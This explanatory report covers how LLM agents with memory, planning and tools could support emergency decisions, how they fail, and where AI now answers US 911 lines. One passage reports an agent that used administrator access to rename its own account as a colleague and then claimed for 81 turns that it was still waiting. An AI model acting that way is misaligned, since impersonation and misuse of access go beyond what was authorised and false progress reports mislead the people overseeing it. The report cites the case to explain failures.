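# LLM agents with memory, planning and tools in emergency decisions: what they can do and how they fail

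## What are an LLM agent and an operational emergency decision?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it delivers an answer or something stops it. An operational emergency decision is a choice that someone has to make while an emergency is under way, such as which ambulance to send, which road to close or whom to evacuate first. Companies have begun to sell or promise AI for such choices. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes an American firm, Ready2Go, that plans to use AI to match requests for help with available resources. It also cites a count by the research organisation RAND of 1,179 AI products with potential applications in emergency management. The count does not list agents separately, and a potential application does not mean that a product already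 works in emergencies.

### From text model to agent

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a large language model (LLM) as a machine for continuing text, and adds that everything it does depends on its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model receives at one time. If asked which roads out of a flooded valley are open, an LLM on its own will produce something that reads like an answer. Unless the context window contains today's road closures, that answer rests on what the model absorbed in training, before the flood. The model also cannot close a road or open a map, because its only output is text.

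The agent loop turns that text into action. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. Ordinary software first loads the standing instructions and the list of available tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, passes it to the model and reads the output. If the output is a final answer, the loop ends. If the output calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context, compresses the context if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop. Because the model determines when the work is over in this design, a model that wrongly treats a job as finished will stop with the job undone unless something outside the model prevents it.

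A tool call is the model's request for a tool, written as structured text with a tool name and arguments. For example, an agent that has to find the care homes threatened by a flood might name a map-query tool and supply two arguments, the forecast flood area for 6 p.m. and the layer of care homes. The model only writes this request, and other software executes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this division of labour central to its definition. The request can be correctly formatted and still be wrong, for instance because it names yesterday's flood area.

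That other software is the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls, stores state and applies whatever checks there are. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, accordingly define an agent as a model plus a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, is stricter and lists four necessary conditions:

- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation
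- a tool interface through which the model perceives and alters its surroundings
- active management of what enters and leaves the context
- at least one control, such as a limit or a verification step, that does not depend on the model's obedience

Definitions conflict over the last condition. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the harness leaves all reasoning to the model and does not check its outputs, although it limits what the tools can reach. For de Macedo, a system with no independent control is a demonstration that trusts the model's output. In an emergency service, a program that sends whatever evacuation notice the model drafts would count as an agent under the looser definition but not under de Macedo's. The looser definition seems more useful for judging real products because it leaves open whether a given harness has a working check, while de Macedo's assumes it does.

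A trajectory is the full record of one run. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence of states, actions and observations (x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on). They pair it with a task specification in four parts: the required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the set of authorised actions, and a budget. A run completes its task if the last state satisfies the outcome. It complies with policy only if every action was also authorised and the conditions held throughout. An agent could finish with a correct evacuation notice on file but have broken its specification by sending an early draft to the public.

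Wang and colleagues analyse a released trajectory that shows why the whole record matters. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and both caused damage.

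### Systems that resemble agents

An LLM agent selects its own next step, whereas a plain chatbot gives a single response to each prompt and the user decides what to do with it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates ordinary generative AI, which gives single responses, from agents that cycle through planning, action and reflection. A product's label is not a reliable guide to which kind it is, because many chat services now run searches and programs before they answer, and they behave as agents while doing so.

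In a fixed automated workflow, a programmer sets the order of steps in advance. For example, when a river gauge passes three metres, the software retrieves the addresses below that level, has an LLM draft a warning, and puts the draft in a duty officer's queue. The LLM writes the draft but does not choose the next step. De Macedo does not count such pipelines as agents because they have no loop. One advantage of the fixed order is that an engineer can list every path through the workflow before anyone uses it.

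A single-purpose predictive model is narrower still. It maps one kind of input to one kind of output, such as rainfall and upstream levels to a forecast water height, and its owners can score that forecast against the height the river reached. An agent may well call such a model as a tool, but good forecasts are little evidence that the agent is reliable, because it can request the forecast for the wrong river or misread the result. Agents also differ in autonomy level, which is how much they may do before a person must decide.

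### Who decides what in an emergency

Titles and laws vary by country. The United States has a national template, the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first published in 2004. According to FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, it applies to every incident regardless of cause or size, from traffic accidents to major disasters. A FEMA course manual, *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025), teaches the roles through a small case. Late on a cold autumn afternoon, a parent rings 911 because a seven-year-old has disappeared, possibly into a large coastal wood.

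A call-taker answers the call and finds out where the emergency is and what kind it is, and a dispatcher sends the crews. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs. They typically have to decide what to send, and where, before they have all the facts. Utah's 911 authority, UCA, says that centres should dispatch high-priority calls as soon as they have verified the location and type of call. The National Emergency Number Association's standard, reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, requires centres to answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95 percent within 20.

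Processing the call takes longer, and the time varies widely between centres. NFPA Journal (2023), a fire-protection magazine, reported an average of 1 minute 18 seconds in centres that followed the call-handling standard NFPA 1225 and nearly 7 minutes in centres that followed no standard. The centres may also differ in staffing and in the calls they receive, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. Mistakes can delay help further. If a crew is sent to the wrong one of two streets with the same name, the patient has to wait while it drives there and then to the right address.

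An incident commander takes charge at the scene. In the manual's case, the commander starts with an emergency medical technician, a search group and an investigation group, and has to choose where to search first. Daylight limits the time available. Searchers sent to the wood can't search the shoreline at the same time, so if the child went to the water, the time they spend in the wood is lost. *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* explains that the commander works to an incident action plan, which sets objectives and activities for a fixed time called an operational period. The commander chooses the length of this period, which can range from one hour to several days. For a small incident, the plan is often spoken.

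The emergency operations centre (EOC) is a physical or virtual room, usually away from the scene, where agencies gather information, find resources and coordinate plans. Its staff support the commander and do not normally command, but some EOCs also direct work at the scene. The manual therefore urges the EOC and the commander to agree, for every incident, who orders resources and who runs shelters. As hundreds of searchers and volunteers arrive, a typical EOC decision is whether to ask neighbouring counties for more trained teams for the night. The request has to go out early enough for those teams to travel before the next operational period, or exhausted people will search in the dark. An unnecessary request takes away cover that a neighbouring county may need the same evening.

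Senior officials sit above both, often organised as a multiagency coordination group. They set policy, rank competing claims on scarce resources and give the commander authority to act, but they do not direct tactics.

### What sets these decisions apart

Information in an emergency arrives in pieces that conflict with each other. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told Daftari that fragmented information sharing is a longstanding problem in the United States, where organisations work in silos and no single one can see a whole incident. She also warned that vendors' demonstrations tend to use controlled scenarios and clean data. Such demonstrations leave out much of the difficulty, because an emergency decision often consists of choosing which of two reports to believe.

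Emergency services can run short of resources well before a disaster. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD, 2026) received 2,948,076 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789 of them, leaving nearly one in five unanswered. At an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, the department calculated that it needed 100 operators over each 24-hour period to meet the 15-second standard, but it had only a fraction of that number. When resources are this short, assigning them to one caller makes them unavailable to others, so a recommendation that is right for that caller can be wrong for the city as a whole.

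Several agencies usually share responsibility for an incident, and the law gives authority to particular people. Where no single agency has primary authority or enough resources, NIMS provides for unified command, in which the participants approve objectives jointly instead of answering to one commander. Elsewhere, authority passes down a chain, sometimes in writing. FEMA's *NIMS Overview for Senior Officials (Executives, Elected, and Appointed)* (2019) includes a sample letter of delegation. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites a federal statute and a presidential directive that require the department to use NIMS. Software holds no office in this chain, so an agent that issues an order does so on some person's authority, whether or not that person has seen the order.

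Many effects are also permanent. Engineers can reset a test database, but, as Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent". Even if a county corrects a mistaken evacuation notice within minutes, thousands of people may already be on the road, some of them driving towards the fire.

Much of emergency managers' work lacks these features. They write plans and organise training before an event, and compile damage reports and claim reimbursement afterwards. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, Kates and Martuscello propose automating routine tasks such as report generation and data entry so that staff have more time for strategic and people-facing work. Mistakes in a grant application can be expensive, but there is normally time for someone else to check it.

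Whether an output is operational depends more on how it is used than on the type of document. The practical test is whether anyone will act on it before somebody has a fair chance to correct it. An incident action plan is paperwork, but crews act on it within the hour. A situation summary written for the archive becomes operational as soon as a commander moves a crew because of it.

### Faults, errors and failures

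Dependability engineers, who study when people can justifiably trust a system, distinguish between failures, errors and faults, although everyday speech uses the three words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error.

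In the example of the two streets with the same name, an address-lookup tool that returns the first match without reporting the second has a fault. The fault can lie dormant for years, until someone calls from the other street. The wrong coordinates in the agent's context are then an error. If the call-taker reads the address back with its district and the caller corrects it, the error disappears and no failure follows. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. If the ambulance leaves for the wrong street, the service has failed. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. For example, an agent told to rank districts by population may do exactly that and put a small district with three care homes last.

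Wang and colleagues apply the scheme to agents and distinguish recovered errors from safety failures. A malformed tool call that the agent notices and repairs is a recovered error, while an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even if the final answer is perfect. They also allow for safe termination, in which the agent abstains or hands the problem to a person as its specification provides. On an emergency line, an agent that stops correctly still leaves the caller waiting if nobody is free to take the call.

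Three failure modes matter most for whether an emergency service can use agents safely. An unchecked action affects something outside the agent and runs before any person or program that could stop it has examined it, as when the agent in the simulated company renamed an account. Error propagation occurs when later steps, other agents or stored memory reuse a mistaken result, as when the same agent spent 81 turns acting on the mistaken conclusion that it had asked the right colleague. Overreliance occurs when a person accepts an AI system's wrong output despite being able to find the error, as when a dispatcher sends a crew to a wrong address supplied by the agent without first reading it back to the caller, who is still on the line.

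## What changes when a language model gains memory, planning and tools?

Before agents became common, researchers mostly gave LLMs one disaster task at a time. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts these tasks into classification, estimation, extraction and generation. One model picked out rescue requests on social media, another estimated the depth of floodwater from photographs, and others drafted warnings or suggested how to evacuate. People or separate programs then had to act on the output.

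Memory, planning and tools let an LLM agent use the output of one job as the input to the next without a person stepping in. This makes the agent useful, but it also lets it act unchecked and carry errors from one job to the next. Without these additions, an LLM's mistake does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it.

In an invented example, a duty officer asks at 9:40 p.m. during a flood which of a town's care homes to evacuate, and by which roads. A sound answer requires the current flood map, a list of residents and the state of the bridges.

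### Memory

An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must supply the officer's question again at every step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls LLMs "memory-less functions".

*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) separates short-term memory, which holds the recent steps in the context window, from long-term memory, which the harness stores elsewhere and retrieves when needed. For an emergency service, it helps to divide long-term memory further into documents that people wrote and approved before the incident and records that the agent writes during it.

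On the night of the flood, the working context would hold the officer's question, the list of tools and the results so far. Compressing this context can lose facts. For example, the summary "roads north of the river mostly open" leaves out the one closed bridge.

Agencies keep much of their knowledge in operating procedures, and they usually give a model the relevant passages through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Staff or software first cut the documents into passages. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the harness converts it to a vector in the same way, finds the few passages whose vectors make the smallest angle with the question's vector, and adds their text to the context. Whenever a procedure changes, somebody has to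 replace the passage and its vector.

Aththanayake, Mallikarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *ResQConnect*, put a good deal of engineering into this step. Their platform turns citizens' requests for help into task lists for floods and landslides in Sri Lanka. They cut the procedures by hand into passages of 120 to 300 words and tagged each with its hazard, document type, phase of operation and issuing agency. An LLM infers the tags of an incoming request, and the harness searches the passages that match. Another LLM call, the assessor, judges whether the results contain concrete instructions. If they don't, a further call rewrites the query and the search runs again:

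q₀ = u

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ if S(Ret(qₜ, K), u) ≥ τ; otherwise qₜ₊₁ = Φ(qₜ, Hₜ)

Here u is the original request, qₜ is the query in round t, and K is the filtered library. Ret retrieves passages, S is the assessor's score, and τ is the pass mark. Φ rewrites the query using the assessor's earlier criticisms, Hₜ. If the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds, the harness searches the web instead. More than 90 percent of requests finish within two rounds.

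Rewriting a message as a search query can drop details. In an example from Aththanayake and colleagues, five tourists write that their bus is stuck in mud, big trees lie on the road, they have no food or water, and a friend has hurt his arm. The rewritten query covers stranded travellers, arm injuries, food and water, and mud, but not the trees. The search will therefore not look for guidance on clearing a road, although the model that writes the tasks still receives the original message.

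An agent can also look up an item by an exact key. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for disease outbreaks whose library has one file of response actions for each of eight diseases. An LLM names the disease and the harness fetches the file with that name. A cholera instruction therefore can't end up in a dengue plan because of similar wording, but if the model names the wrong disease, every instruction it receives is for the wrong disease. The published prompt requires the model to select a disease from the list and gives it no way to answer that none fits, so an outbreak of a ninth disease would probably get the plan for one of the eight.

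*RAPTOR-AI for Disaster OODA Loop* (Yasuno, 2026) arranges the library as a tree. (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, a military model of decision-making.) The bottom level holds 4,250 overlapping passages from 46 tsunami documents, combined with the pictures on their pages. The level above holds an LLM's summaries of 18 clusters of passages, and the top holds one summary of everything. The system can retrieve a passage for a question about shutting off a damaged gas line, or a summary for a broader question about rebuilding a coast. The documents date from 1958 to 2018, so some of their advice may be out of date.

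A controller chooses how to search this tree. It estimates the probability P(s) that a question is factual, procedural, analytical or a request for synthesis, and computes the entropy H = −Σ P(s) log P(s). If H is below 0.3, it searches the passages directly; between 0.3 and 0.7, it works through the tree; and above 0.7, it combines text and images. H measures uncertainty about the type of question, not its difficulty, so a question that is certainly analytical has an entropy near zero and would wrongly get the quick search meant for simple facts.

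Records that pass between shifts are harder to manage than documents, because nobody approves them in advance. Molinari and Ciravegna describe three operations: writing an item, reading it back, and condensing many items into a more general one. Suppose a crew reports at 8 p.m. that water has closed Mill Bridge. The harness records the closure with its time and source. At 2 a.m. the next shift's agent asks about roads near the bridge, and the harness ranks the stored records by how recent, relevant and important they are.

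If the bridge reopened at midnight, a memory that only adds records would return both the 8 p.m. closure and the reopening, so a person or program has to mark the closure as out of date. Harnesses keep memory small by merging similar items, deleting the oldest or setting expiry times, but these methods carry risks. For example, deleting the oldest record first would remove the closure before later notes about sandbags, even if the bridge were still shut.

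Memory lets an LLM use facts that are not in the current request. It also introduces a new kind of mistake, in which the model treats a stale, incomplete or mismatched record as the present state of the world. The mistake lasts longer when the agent wrote the record itself, because later shifts use the same record.

### Planning

A bare LLM can already write a plan, but it can't find out that the plan has failed.

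In one-pass planning, the model writes all the steps before any of them runs. The officer can read the whole plan before it starts, which suits a service that works from written plans. But if the only satellite image turns out to be a week old, the remaining steps still use it.

ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, adds a short piece of written reasoning before each tool call in the agent loop. On the flooded night, an agent using ReAct might search for a recent image, find that cloud hides the ground in the newest photograph, and ask for a radar image instead, because radar works through cloud and darkness. However, the officer has no complete plan to approve beforehand, and a misleading result can affect every later step.

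A model can also use search to compare alternatives. It drafts several possible next steps, scores them, develops the best one and goes back to try another if that one turns out badly. Molinari and Ciravegna classify two such methods, Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search, as tree-based planning. An agent could use search to compare evacuating the larger home first with evacuating the one nearer the river.

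The result of planning depends on how the plans are scored. If the model that drafts the plans also scores them, and it has no record that a bridge is shut, it can give high scores to plans that use that bridge. The agent can also backtrack only before it acts on a plan. Once a bus has left, for example, the agent can't undo that step.

Some parts of an evacuation can be stated as exact mathematical problems, and conventional software handles these better than an LLM writing prose. Deciding which vehicle collects whom, in what order and over which roads is a vehicle-routing problem. The LLM can translate the request into quantities and constraints for a solver, a role Molinari and Ciravegna call "LLM-as-Facilitator". For general planning problems, it may translate the request into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that planning software can read.

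ResQConnect hands its deliveries to a solver, which minimises

Z = T + S + L + R

T is total travel time. S is the sum of the arrival times, each multiplied by the request's priority. L is a priority-weighted penalty for requests that get no delivery, and R is a penalty for stretches of route that were not in the previous plan. Without R, the solver would redirect drivers for tiny gains.

Solving the whole problem again after every new request would also keep changing the drivers' orders. The harness therefore calculates a disruption score, D, from the new request's urgency, its distance from existing routes and the slack left in the schedule. It solves the problem again only if D reaches a threshold:

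Θ(t) = Θ₀e^(−α(t − t_last))

After each full solution, at time t_last, the threshold resets to Θ₀ and then falls at a rate set by α. A request too small to trigger a new full solution at first may therefore trigger one later. Until then, the harness inserts requests into existing routes wherever that increases the routing objective least.

A solver works on the problem it receives, including any assumptions built into it. Aththanayake and colleagues require each location to get its whole delivery from one vehicle, because they consider split deliveries infeasible in a disaster. Under that rule, a free motorcycle can't take insulin to a household now and leave the food for another vehicle in the morning. The researchers explain their rule, but an LLM may drop or invent a constraint while translating a problem for the solver without giving a reason, and the solver's answer will look just as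 exact.

A system can also combine fixed rules with LLM planning. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a disaster-response system in which fixed rules assign routine tasks and determine when a case needs human review. An LLM-based component reorganizes the team of agents for situations the rules don't cover, for example by adding a hazardous-materials coordinator after a chemical leak. The design is illustrative, but the division seems sensible because it keeps the unpredictable LLM component away from tasks that rules already handle well.

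Planning lets an LLM pursue a goal over many steps and change course when a result is unexpected. It also introduces a new kind of mistake, a plan that rests on a false premise or misses a constraint. This can be harder to spot than a single wrong answer because the plan's steps are consistent with each other.

### Tools

To find the threatened care homes on the flooded night, the model might write this tool call:

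```
{
  "name": "find_care_homes",
  "arguments": {
    "flood_map": "F-118",
    "distance_m": 200
  }
}
```

Each argument in this invented tool has a type. The flood map must be the name of a stored map, and the distance must be a whole number of metres. The harness can reject a call that leaves out the map or gives the distance as "two hundred". These checks would not catch a distance of 20 where the procedure requires 200, because both are whole numbers.

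Coordinates are easy to get wrong. Latitude 51.2 and longitude −1.3 mark a point in southern England. If the model swaps them, both numbers still pass the type check, but the point is now in the Indian Ocean. To catch the swap, the harness needs to check that the location makes sense, for example by requiring every point to be inside the county.

*GeoDisaster* (2026) extends typed requests from tools to other agents. A coordinating agent assigns work to three specialists, one for map operations, one for images, and one for calculation and planning. Earlier systems for analysing satellite data passed free-form instructions between agents, so they had no way to detect an answer that sounded plausible but was spatially invalid. GeoDisaster replaces those instructions with typed contracts that limit what each specialist may do at each step.

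Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gives agents and data sources a common interface. The owner of a data source runs an MCP server that provides access to it. A client in the agent's software requests a list of the server's tools, which includes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client forwards the request to the server and returns the result.

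A county could put its road-closure database behind one such server, and a neighbouring county's agent could then use it without a new connector. But a server can follow the protocol and still return last week's closures. The model also chooses between tools largely by their names and descriptions. If one tool lists planned roadworks, another lists emergency closures, and both descriptions begin "Returns closed roads", the model is likely to choose the wrong one at some point.

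Tools let an LLM look up current facts, calculate exactly and change things outside itself. But the LLM can also choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong argument. The harm depends on what the tool does. After a mistaken map query, the agent can simply run another, but the same mistake with a tool that sends alerts or moves vehicles can warn the wrong people or send a vehicle to the wrong place.

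### The flooded night, step by step

The town and all names and figures are invented. A council procedure in the agent's library requires the evacuation of any care home within 200 metres of floodwater. The agent works through seven steps to answer the officer's question.

| Step | What the agent does | What the harness stores | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a satellite image | Searches a catalogue for images taken since noon | Radar image R-118, taken at 6:10 p.m. | Image name and time |
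| 2. Map the water | Runs a water-detection program on R-118 | Flood map F-118, covering 4.2 square kilometres | Map name and time |
| 3. Overlay roads | Lays F-118 over the road map and removes flooded stretches | Road network N-118, with 14 stretches closed | Network name; F-118 for the next search |
| 4. Locate residents | Searches the care-home register within 200 metres of F-118 | Alder House: 38 residents, 9 in wheelchairs. Mill Lodge: 22 residents, 4 in wheelchairs | Addresses and numbers |
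| 5. Choose routes | Asks a routing program for the quickest way to the rest centre over N-118 | Alder House by Hill Road, 12 minutes; Mill Lodge by Station Road, 19 minutes | Routes and times |
| 6. Assign vehicles | Gives a solver the residents, routes and free vehicles | Coach and two vans to Alder House; minibus and one van to Mill Lodge; one van returns to Alder House | Vehicle list and timings |
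| 7. Draft the alert | Writes messages to the two managers and the drivers | Draft, marked as awaiting approval | Draft to the duty officer |

Other programs do most of the technical work here, so the LLM's own mistakes are most likely to arise in the handovers between steps.

The handover in step 3 is faulty because it passes on the name of the road network without the capture time of the image behind it. At 9:40 p.m. that image is three and a half hours old. It showed Hill Road dry at 6:10, and the routing program still treats the road as dry. The capture time is in the trajectory, but the routing program never received it. If every map and route carried this time, the harness could require a newer image or a report from a crew before anyone drives along Hill Road.

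The vehicle plan has a different fault. It leaves no seats for carers on the minibus from Mill Lodge. The solver correctly schedules a second van trip for the ninth wheelchair user at Alder House, since each van carries four wheelchairs. But it fills all 18 passenger seats on the minibus with Mill Lodge's other 18 residents, because nobody specified that carers have to travel too. The manager of Mill Lodge would notice the problem at once if someone checked the plan with her before the minibus arrived.

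The most dangerous mistake may be one that the officer can't see in the alert. A third home, Birch Court, was 260 metres from the water at 6:10, outside the 200-metre limit. If the river has since risen to within 200 metres of it, Birch Court belongs on the list, but the draft names only the other two homes and gives no sign that one is missing.

### Four published designs and their tests

Disaster Copilot is the least developed of four designs that researchers have published for emergency work; the other three exist as software. Mao and colleagues cite it as a proposed concept in which several agents would support human decision-makers, and Li and colleagues (2025), who proposed it, call it a vision in their title. It therefore provides no basis for claims about performance.

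| | RAPTOR-AI | ResQConnect | EpiPlanAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers from tsunami documents | Task lists, delivery routes and offline advice | Task lists for disease outbreaks |
| Memory | Tree of passages and summaries | Tagged passages and a shared incident record | One file per disease, plus earlier feedback |
| Planning | Entropy rule that picks a search method | Fixed sequence with a retry loop, and a routing solver | Fixed sequence with a branch for feedback |
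| Tools | Document and image search | Document search, web search and routing | Retrieval and code |
| Authors' test | Search and answer quality on past documents | LLM judge, simulated deliveries and a phone test | 25 professionals and 16 scenarios |

All three systems have some form of memory and planning, but none lets an LLM freely choose its next action. They are closer to fixed workflows with a few decision points than to the open agent loop. Aththanayake and colleagues chose a controlled order of steps for ResQConnect because the stakes are high. An administrator also has to approve the demands that the LLM extracts before they reach the routing solver. This is a reasonable way to build for emergencies, but good results from these systems are weak evidence of how well an agent that picks its own steps would perform.

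In its main result, ResQConnect had an average quality score of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 61.4 for a standard RAG system. Both systems used the same library and the same model, GPT-4o, and the judge did not know which system had produced which output. But the judge was itself an LLM, and its printed instructions tell it to grade only the retrieved passages. The score is therefore better evidence that the retry loop finds useful passages than that the resulting tasks are right, although the paper presents it as a measure of task quality.

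Of the parts added one at a time, filtering by tags improved relevance the most, and the assessor improved safety and specificity the most. The full system took 3.3 to 3.5 times as long as standard RAG. That delay matters on an emergency desk, though perhaps much less than a wrong instruction would.

One printed request comes from a person abroad whose family has had no electricity for three days and is short of food. The request doesn't say how many people need help, but the generated task list calls for six food packs and six bottles of water. The number may come from a form field that is not shown in the paper. If it does not, the model invented a quantity that would go to the routing solver as a fact.

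Aththanayake and colleagues tested the routing in 13 simulated scenarios. Their method called the solver 75 to 85 percent less often than one that solved the problem again after every event, and its priority-weighted response times were within 7 to 12 percent of that method's. They contradict themselves about how often the triggered solutions improved the plan by more than 5 percent, reporting only 5 to 7 percent of them in the results but the majority in the discussion. If the results are right, the trigger reduces solver calls mainly by firing less often, and it is poor at identifying when a new plan would help.

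The offline part of ResQConnect is a small model that runs on a phone and answers questions when the network is down. It produced about 54 tokens (word fragments) a second on a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra, fast enough for conversation. Training on disaster questions raised the semantic similarity between its answers and the reference answers from 17 to 30 percent, which is still too low to show that a person in an emergency could rely on the advice.

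Yasuno reports that 81 percent of RAPTOR-AI's top ten search results were relevant, against 58 percent for standard RAG. Accuracy in breaking a question into actionable steps fell from 0.75 to 0.64 without the controller, which suggests that choosing a search method helps despite the odd entropy rule. Other figures are hard to reconcile, such as the time to build a tree from 4,000 passages, which is 127 seconds in one place and 82 minutes in another. Yasuno also acknowledges that the system has few ways to accept human corrections and can't take in live information during a disaster, so it can help a planner learn from 2011 but could not have told the duty officer whether Hill Road was open.

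Of the three systems, only EpiPlanAgent has a published test in which professionals produced plans with and without it. It breaks official trigger conditions into yes-or-no points, checks the outbreak report against them, and writes a task list with a responsible party and a time limit for each action. For a dengue case, one stored action requires the district's disease-control centre to trace the patient's movements over the 14 days before the illness began and to finish within 24 hours.

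Experts checked each plan against a list of actions that national guidelines require. Plans made by hand contained 68.7 percent of these actions and took 24.5 minutes on average. Plans made with the system contained 78.0 percent at first and 82.4 percent after a round of simulated expert feedback, and took less than two minutes. The fairer comparison is 78.0 with 68.7, because there is no sign that the manual planners also got feedback. The measure also counts only the required actions that a plan includes, so a plan that listed every action in the disease's file could score very well and still give staff unnecessary work during an outbreak.

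Mao and colleagues also describe their system inconsistently. They report a time saving of 93.9 percent, which matches the times they give in minutes, but in the conclusion they put it at 61.8 percent. They say they divided the 25 participants between manual and assisted planning, yet their results for users of the system cover all 25. In the abstract, they say EpiPlanAgent has modules that simulate a scenario and verify the plan, but the workflow they describe has neither, and they list agents for both jobs under future work.

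## Where are these systems in use, and what rules apply to them?

Several American emergency services let AI speak to callers or prompt the staff who take calls. Most of these systems work on non-emergency lines, and the rest do narrow tasks on emergency calls. As far as public accounts show, none of the services described below lets software dispatch a crew on its own, but some let it complete a call without any staff member hearing it.

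### A large market at an early stage

The RAND count of 1,179 products that Daftari cites comes from Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*. They listed 45 kinds of emergency-management task, then searched between October 2025 and March 2026 for products that might help with them, using LLM queries, company databases, web searches, lists of conference exhibitors and recommendations. They found 1,892 candidates, and removing duplicates and products outside their scope left 1,179 products from 717 companies. A pipeline of several LLM agents then collected each product's features from public sources, and automated tools and human experts verified the results.

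Of these products, 53 percent serve response, 36 percent recovery and 12 percent preparedness (figures are rounded). About half were built for emergency management or have a documented use in it, while more than 40 percent are general-purpose products not designed specifically for emergencies. Every kind of task has at least nine products, but most cover only part of the task, so an agency would have to combine several. One in five can't work without another product. Coordination between organisations is among the worst-served areas, although it is one of the hardest parts of a large emergency.

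Jensen and colleagues found that most state, local, tribal and territorial emergency offices were at the earliest stages of adoption, and that larger and richer offices were ahead of the rest. Utilities, nonprofits and public health agencies seem to be further along, mainly in administration and communication. The researchers did not observe which products particular offices use, and they did not test how well any product performs.

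Their method also favours companies that have a strong online presence and clearly mention AI on their websites. It therefore easily finds firms that describe an old forecasting tool as AI, but may miss firms that say little about their technology. Buyers face a related problem, because few vendors offer assurances about their AI governance that an outsider can verify.

### What the software may do alone

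The table separates live use from pilots. "Unconfirmed" means that public accounts call a system AI without identifying the kind of model behind it.

| Place and job | Status | LLM | What the software may do alone | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, repeat calls about crashes | Live since late 2023 | Unconfirmed | Ask whether the call is about a known crash, and say that 911 knows about it | The caller gives any answer except yes |
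| Craighead County, Arkansas, non-emergency line | Two-day test in September 2026, then live | Unconfirmed | Transfer calls, text links, log a case for an officer | The caller uses a trigger word, the case seems urgent, or a dispatcher steps in |
| Snohomish County, Washington, non-emergency line (Ava) | Live since late 2024 | Unconfirmed | Question callers and record their reports | The call is an emergency, or the caller asks for a person |
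| Snohomish County, 911 calls (Cora) | Pilot | Unconfirmed | Log notes and show reference material | A dispatcher handles the whole call |
| San Diego County, non-emergency line | Live since early 2026 | Unconfirmed | Route calls | The software can't tell where a call belongs |
| Lake County, Indiana, non-emergency line (Ava) | Live | Unconfirmed | Answer calls | Unconfirmed, but a staff member checks Ava's work |
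| Seattle, prompts on medical calls | Live since December 2023 | Unconfirmed | Show a prompt to the dispatcher | The dispatcher decides every call |
| Seattle, notes at the scene | Six-month pilot from August 2026 | Yes | Transcribe speech and extract medical facts | The crew checks the text before using it |

Only the last of these systems definitely includes an LLM. Ava and San Diego's system probably do too, because they respond to whatever callers say, but software can also recognise speech and match phrases without an LLM. Results from these services are therefore uncertain evidence about LLM agents.

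### Non-emergency lines

In many American emergency call centres, the same people answer 911 and the non-emergency line, so a complaint about fireworks can delay the answer to a call about a cardiac arrest. Snohomish County's non-emergency calls rose by 90 percent in five years, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. In response, the county introduced Ava, a voice assistant from the Seattle start-up Aurelian.

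With the centre's permission, a FOX 13 reporter made a mock call about a car parked in a fire lane. Ava asked for a name, an address and the reason for the call, then asked a few follow-up questions and said that a dispatcher would review the report. The call took about three minutes. Because the caller was calm and the problem was simple, the test shows little about how Ava handles someone who is frightened or does not realise that a situation is urgent.

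KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls in the county since 2024, on a line where callers could previously wait 10 to 15 minutes. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that Ava answered more than 35,000 calls in six months in Lake County, Indiana, and that Aurelian has more than 60 agencies as customers. The product is well past the demonstration stage, but these figures don't measure how often Ava misjudged a call.

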